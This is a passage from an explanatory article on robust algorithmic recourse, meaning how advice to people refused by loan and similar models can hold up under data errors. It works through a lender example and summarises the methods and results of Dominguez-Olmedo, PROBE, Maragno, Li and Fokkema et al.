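| Euclidean distance at most 5 | 1.41 | 37.1 | 17.1 |
| Sizes add up to at most 5 | 1 | 35 | 15 |

The extra effort, as a share of the original effort, is at most ε‖w‖*/(w·a). For this applicant this ratio is 10/10, so the effort doubles. The relative increase is largest for the people closest to approval. Someone with an income of 58 and the same debt needs a rise of 2 if the data are exact, but 12 if they are uncertain.

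The wording of the advice also matters. If the advice is to "raise income by 20", any error in the recorded income carries over into the result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately use this form. With "reach an income of 65" instead, only the error in debt remains, provided that the applicant can verify the new income, and 65 is enough even if the debt is 35. An applicant whose income really is 50 then needs a rise of only 15.

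### When one feature affects another

The full version of robust recourse includes a causal model of how changing one feature affects the others. Suppose people reduce their debt by 1 for every 4 of extra income. If the data are exact, raising income by 8 is enough, because debt also falls by 2. If both recorded figures can be off by 5, raising income by 16 is enough.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead define the uncertainty region by letting each deviation spread through the causal model. If income is lower by 5, debt is also higher by 1.25, and the applicant needs a rise of 17. This makes sense for a real change in circumstances, such as a pay cut, but less so for a typing error, because mistyping an income doesn't change the applicant's debt.

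### Who pays for the margin

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested logistic regressions and small neural networks on data about credit, income and reoffending. For each piece of advice, they searched for the smallest change in the person's features that would undo it. Ordinary advice sometimes failed after a change of about a millionth of a standard deviation. Advice designed for errors of 0.01 or 0.1 standard deviations held up against errors of that size, but it required larger changes from the person as the error size grew. For weekly working hours, 0.1 standard deviations is about 1.2 hours. Some advice designed for errors of 0.5 standard deviations failed, because the method used to generate it treats the model as linear when finding the worst error.

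The search shows that a harmful error exists, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary errors are harmful. Some of the advice was also hypothetical, because the only feature treated as changeable in the COMPAS data was a person's number of previous crimes, which nobody can reduce.

Part of the extra effort comes from features that people can't change, because errors in these features widen the required margin and people have to make up for them by changing other features. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore trained models with a penalty for relying on unchangeable features. This lowered the average effort that robust advice required by up to 60%, while accuracy fell by at most 2%. Models that used only changeable features could reduce the effort even further, but they were sometimes much less accurate and left more people without advice. The penalty shifts some of the burden from the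 applicant to the lender, who has to accept a slightly less accurate model.

Robust advice may not exist. If a model alternates between approval and refusal in bands narrower than the possible error in a person's data, no change can guarantee approval. For a linear model, robust advice normally exists for everyone if at least one changeable feature has a non-zero weight and no upper limit.

### Accepting some chance of failure

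A worst-case margin guards against the worst combination of errors, even if it is very unlikely. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, instead let the user choose an acceptable probability of failure, r. Their method, PROBE, looks for a change that takes little effort and has a failure probability of at most r.

They assume independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ in every feature. If advice leads to a score s above the threshold of a linear model, it fails with probability

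1 − Φ( s / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When s is 0, as with the cheapest advice, this is exactly one half. To reach a failure probability of r, the advice needs a margin of

s = σ‖w‖₂ Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

For the lender's applicant, suppose the errors in income and debt each have a standard deviation of 3:

| Accepted chance of failure | Rise in income |
|---|---|
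| 50% | 10.0 |
| 35% | 11.6 |
| 5% | 17.0 |
| 1% | 19.9 |
| 0.1% | 23.1 |

A small rise gains the first few points of safety, and each further point requires a larger additional rise. No finite rise brings the probability of failure to zero, because a normally distributed error can be arbitrarily large.

For nonlinear models, PROBE uses the model's slope at the recommended point. The formula is then an approximation, so the chosen r is a target rather than a strict limit.

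Pawelczyk and colleagues tested PROBE with r at 35%. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the average failure rate and cost (the sum of the changes) for logistic regressions. "Ordinary" is a standard search for nearby approved inputs, and "worst-case" is the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

| Dataset | Ordinary | PROBE | Worst-case |
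|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 46%, 0.62 | 34%, 1.56 | 2%, 2.68 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 47%, 0.22 | 28%, 0.63 | 0%, 1.74 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45%, 0.49 | 24%, 0.60 | 35%, 1.27 |

Ordinary advice failed almost half the time, as the formula predicts. On neural networks it failed 43% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% to 35% for PROBE. On the same networks, the worst-case method found working advice for only 2% to 6% of people.

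Pawelczyk and colleagues say that PROBE recommends smaller changes than the worst-case methods and that its advice is more robust. For logistic regressions, its changes were smaller on all three datasets, but its advice failed far more often on two of them. The comparison is also uneven because they set the radius of the worst-case method to 0.01, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, so its guarantee didn't cover most of the noise. That method still had low failure rates on two datasets, probably because it recommended much larger changes than the radius required.

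A target of 35% also means that about one person in three makes the recommended change and is still refused. That might be tolerable if trying again is easy, but someone who has to leave a job or sell a car to follow the advice would probably choose a much lower target.

### Regions of valid outcomes

Advice can also be a range of values. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, give the example of a loan that the model would approve for any salary between $50,000 and $54,200. Their method finds the point closest to the person's data for which the model approves every input within a distance ρ of that point. If distance is measured with the maximum norm, the region is a box, and the person can choose each feature's value independently within it.

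The method alternates between two problems. The first is to find the point requiring the least change that is still accepted under every error on a list, which initially contains only an error of zero. The second is to find an error of size at most ρ that leads to a refusal at this point. If such an error exists, the method adds it to the list and repeats both steps. Otherwise, it stops.

For the lender's applicant with ρ = 5, the first point is an income of 60 and a debt of 30. Solving the second problem shows that an income of 55 and a debt of 35 would lead to a refusal. Once this error is added to the list, the point that requires the least change is an income of 70 and a debt of 30, and no further error leads to a refusal. The region is an income from 65 to 75 and a debt from 25 to 35.

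An exact solver handles each problem, and it needs full access to the model. The guarantee holds in every case, to within a tiny numerical tolerance. Decision trees need an extra step because their output jumps at each cut-off, so the alternation might never end. Maragno and colleagues replace the tree's output with a continuous function that gives the same classes everywhere except at the cut-offs.

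The table gives results for 20 people in a diabetes dataset with eight features, each scaled from 0 to 1. The radius was 0.05 and the time limit was 1,000 seconds. The times are averages over the finished cases.

| Model | Seconds | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, at most 3 questions deep | 1.1 | 0 of 20 |
| Neural network, 50 units | 1.8 | 0 of 20 |
| Random forest, 20 trees | 89 | 2 of 20 |
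| Random forest, 100 trees | 454 | 13 of 20 |
| Boosted trees, 100 trees | – | 20 of 20 |

An unfinished search can still return advice with a smaller region. For the 100 boosted trees, the average radius was 0.022 instead of 0.05.

Maragno and colleagues also compared their method with the older method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on four small neural networks, with ten people for each network. The older method's advice had the full margin for 50% to 80% of people at a radius of 0.1, and for 0% to 40% at 0.2. The advice from Maragno and colleagues' method had the full margin for everyone at both radii, except two people in the diabetes data at 0.2. The older method's linear approximation probably explains much of the gap, since a radius of 0.1 here is at least 0.2 standard deviations.

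A region gives a stronger guarantee than PROBE but usually requires more effort. The lender's applicant needs a rise of 20 to reach the centre of the region, but a rise of 17 is enough to reduce the chance of failure to 5%.

### Errors in the record and errors in the action

PROBE and the regions of Maragno and colleagues are meant for people who carry out advice imprecisely. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the example of someone who is advised to earn $500 more and gets a rise of $499.95. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues address errors in the person's data before the action. If features don't affect each other, the mathematics is the same, because both cases result in x + a plus an error. But an applicant can see that a pay rise fell short and keep trying, whereas an error in the lender's records may stay hidden until the applicant is refused again.

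To cover both errors in the recorded data and a shortfall in the applicant's change, a margin must be at least as large as their sum. An applicant may read "Income from 65 to 75 and debt from 25 to 35" as permission to stop at 65, which uses up the allowance for error in income. Errors of 5 in both figures would then lead to a refusal. If both recorded figures can be off by 5 and the rise in income can also fall short by 5, the advice has to be to raise income by 25.

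The required change also depends on whether the error recurs. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies people who receive a second decision after acting on advice, and treats the unobserved influences on a person at the two decisions as separate but possibly related. Recording errors can be related in the same way. If the lender makes exactly the same errors both times, they cancel out, and the applicant needs a rise of only 10. If the second application uses correct figures, the rise has to be 20. If it contains new errors of up to 5 in each figure, the rise has to be 30.

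Some recent work deals with uncertainty about the effects of an action. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, give the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are related. The data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. Under each assumption, the advice that takes the least effort fails if the other assumption is true. Advice to change both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works either way.

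Li and colleagues' method can require advice to work under every causal model that fits the data, or only under a chosen share of them. Relaxing this requirement can help fewer people even though more receive advice. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, the strict version gave advice to 341 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them. A relaxed version gave advice to 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184, so the number of people whose advice failed rose from 90 to 252.

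Later changes to the model are a separate problem. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) point out in *ElliCE* that advice valid for one model may fail under another that is almost as good.

### Why scores can't always point the way smoothly

People may also try to use attributions as advice, for example by raising a feature with a large positive score. Small input errors can change these scores abruptly, so ideally the scores would vary smoothly as well as always point towards recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can do both for every model.

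An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a good enough outcome whenever the person can reach one by moving a distance of at most δ. Only the direction of the scores matters, and if no such outcome is within reach, the scores can be anything. An attribution is robust if its scores are continuous, so they don't jump when the input changes slightly.

The conflict already appears with one feature and the model f = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 2 and can move by at most 2. Moving left by 2 changes the output by 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 0.5. Moving right by 2 changes it by 4 + 4x, which is enough if x is at least −0.5. The score must therefore be negative below −0.5, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.5, where only moving right works. A continuous score must then be zero somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A person at that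 point gets no direction from the score, even though anyone in this range could reach the goal by moving either way.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives a score of 2x for this model. The score is continuous and fails only at x = 0. Other failures affect more people. For f = e^(−x²), integrated gradients with a starting point of 0 gives a negative score everywhere except at 0. A person far to the right who wants a lower output should move further right, but the score points left.

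Fokkema and colleagues also describe a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. When the two are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker would help. For one such picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based methods all produced flat maps that did not show a useful way to change it.

The theorem proves only that some models cause this conflict. Both properties can hold together if the approved inputs form a closed convex set, in which the straight line between any two approved inputs contains only approved inputs. Every refused person then has a single nearest approved input, which moves gradually as the person's data change, and the scores can point to it. The lender's model meets this condition. If a disc of refusals lies inside a region of approvals, a person at its centre could leave in any direction, and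 people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice.

With one feature, the two properties are also compatible if a gap separates the people who should move left from those who should move right. Suppose the person with f = x² wants to increase f by 5 instead of 2. Moving left works only if x is below −0.25, and moving right works only if x is above 0.25. Nobody in between can reach the goal, so the score can safely pass through zero there.

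Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of options instead of a single direction. In the original example, everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 would see both directions. One option would still disappear at each end of that range, but a valid one would always remain.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust recourse, because advice can differ sharply between two similar people and still work for both. Suppose the recorded value of x in the original example may be off by 0.3. "Move right by 2" then works for any recorded value of at least −0.2, and "move left by 2" works for any value up to 0.2, so everyone has advice that works despite the error. If x may be off by 0.6, a person recorded at 0 has no such advice, because the true value could be −0.6, where only moving left works, or 0.6, where only moving right works. This person needs a measurement accurate to within 0.5 before acting.
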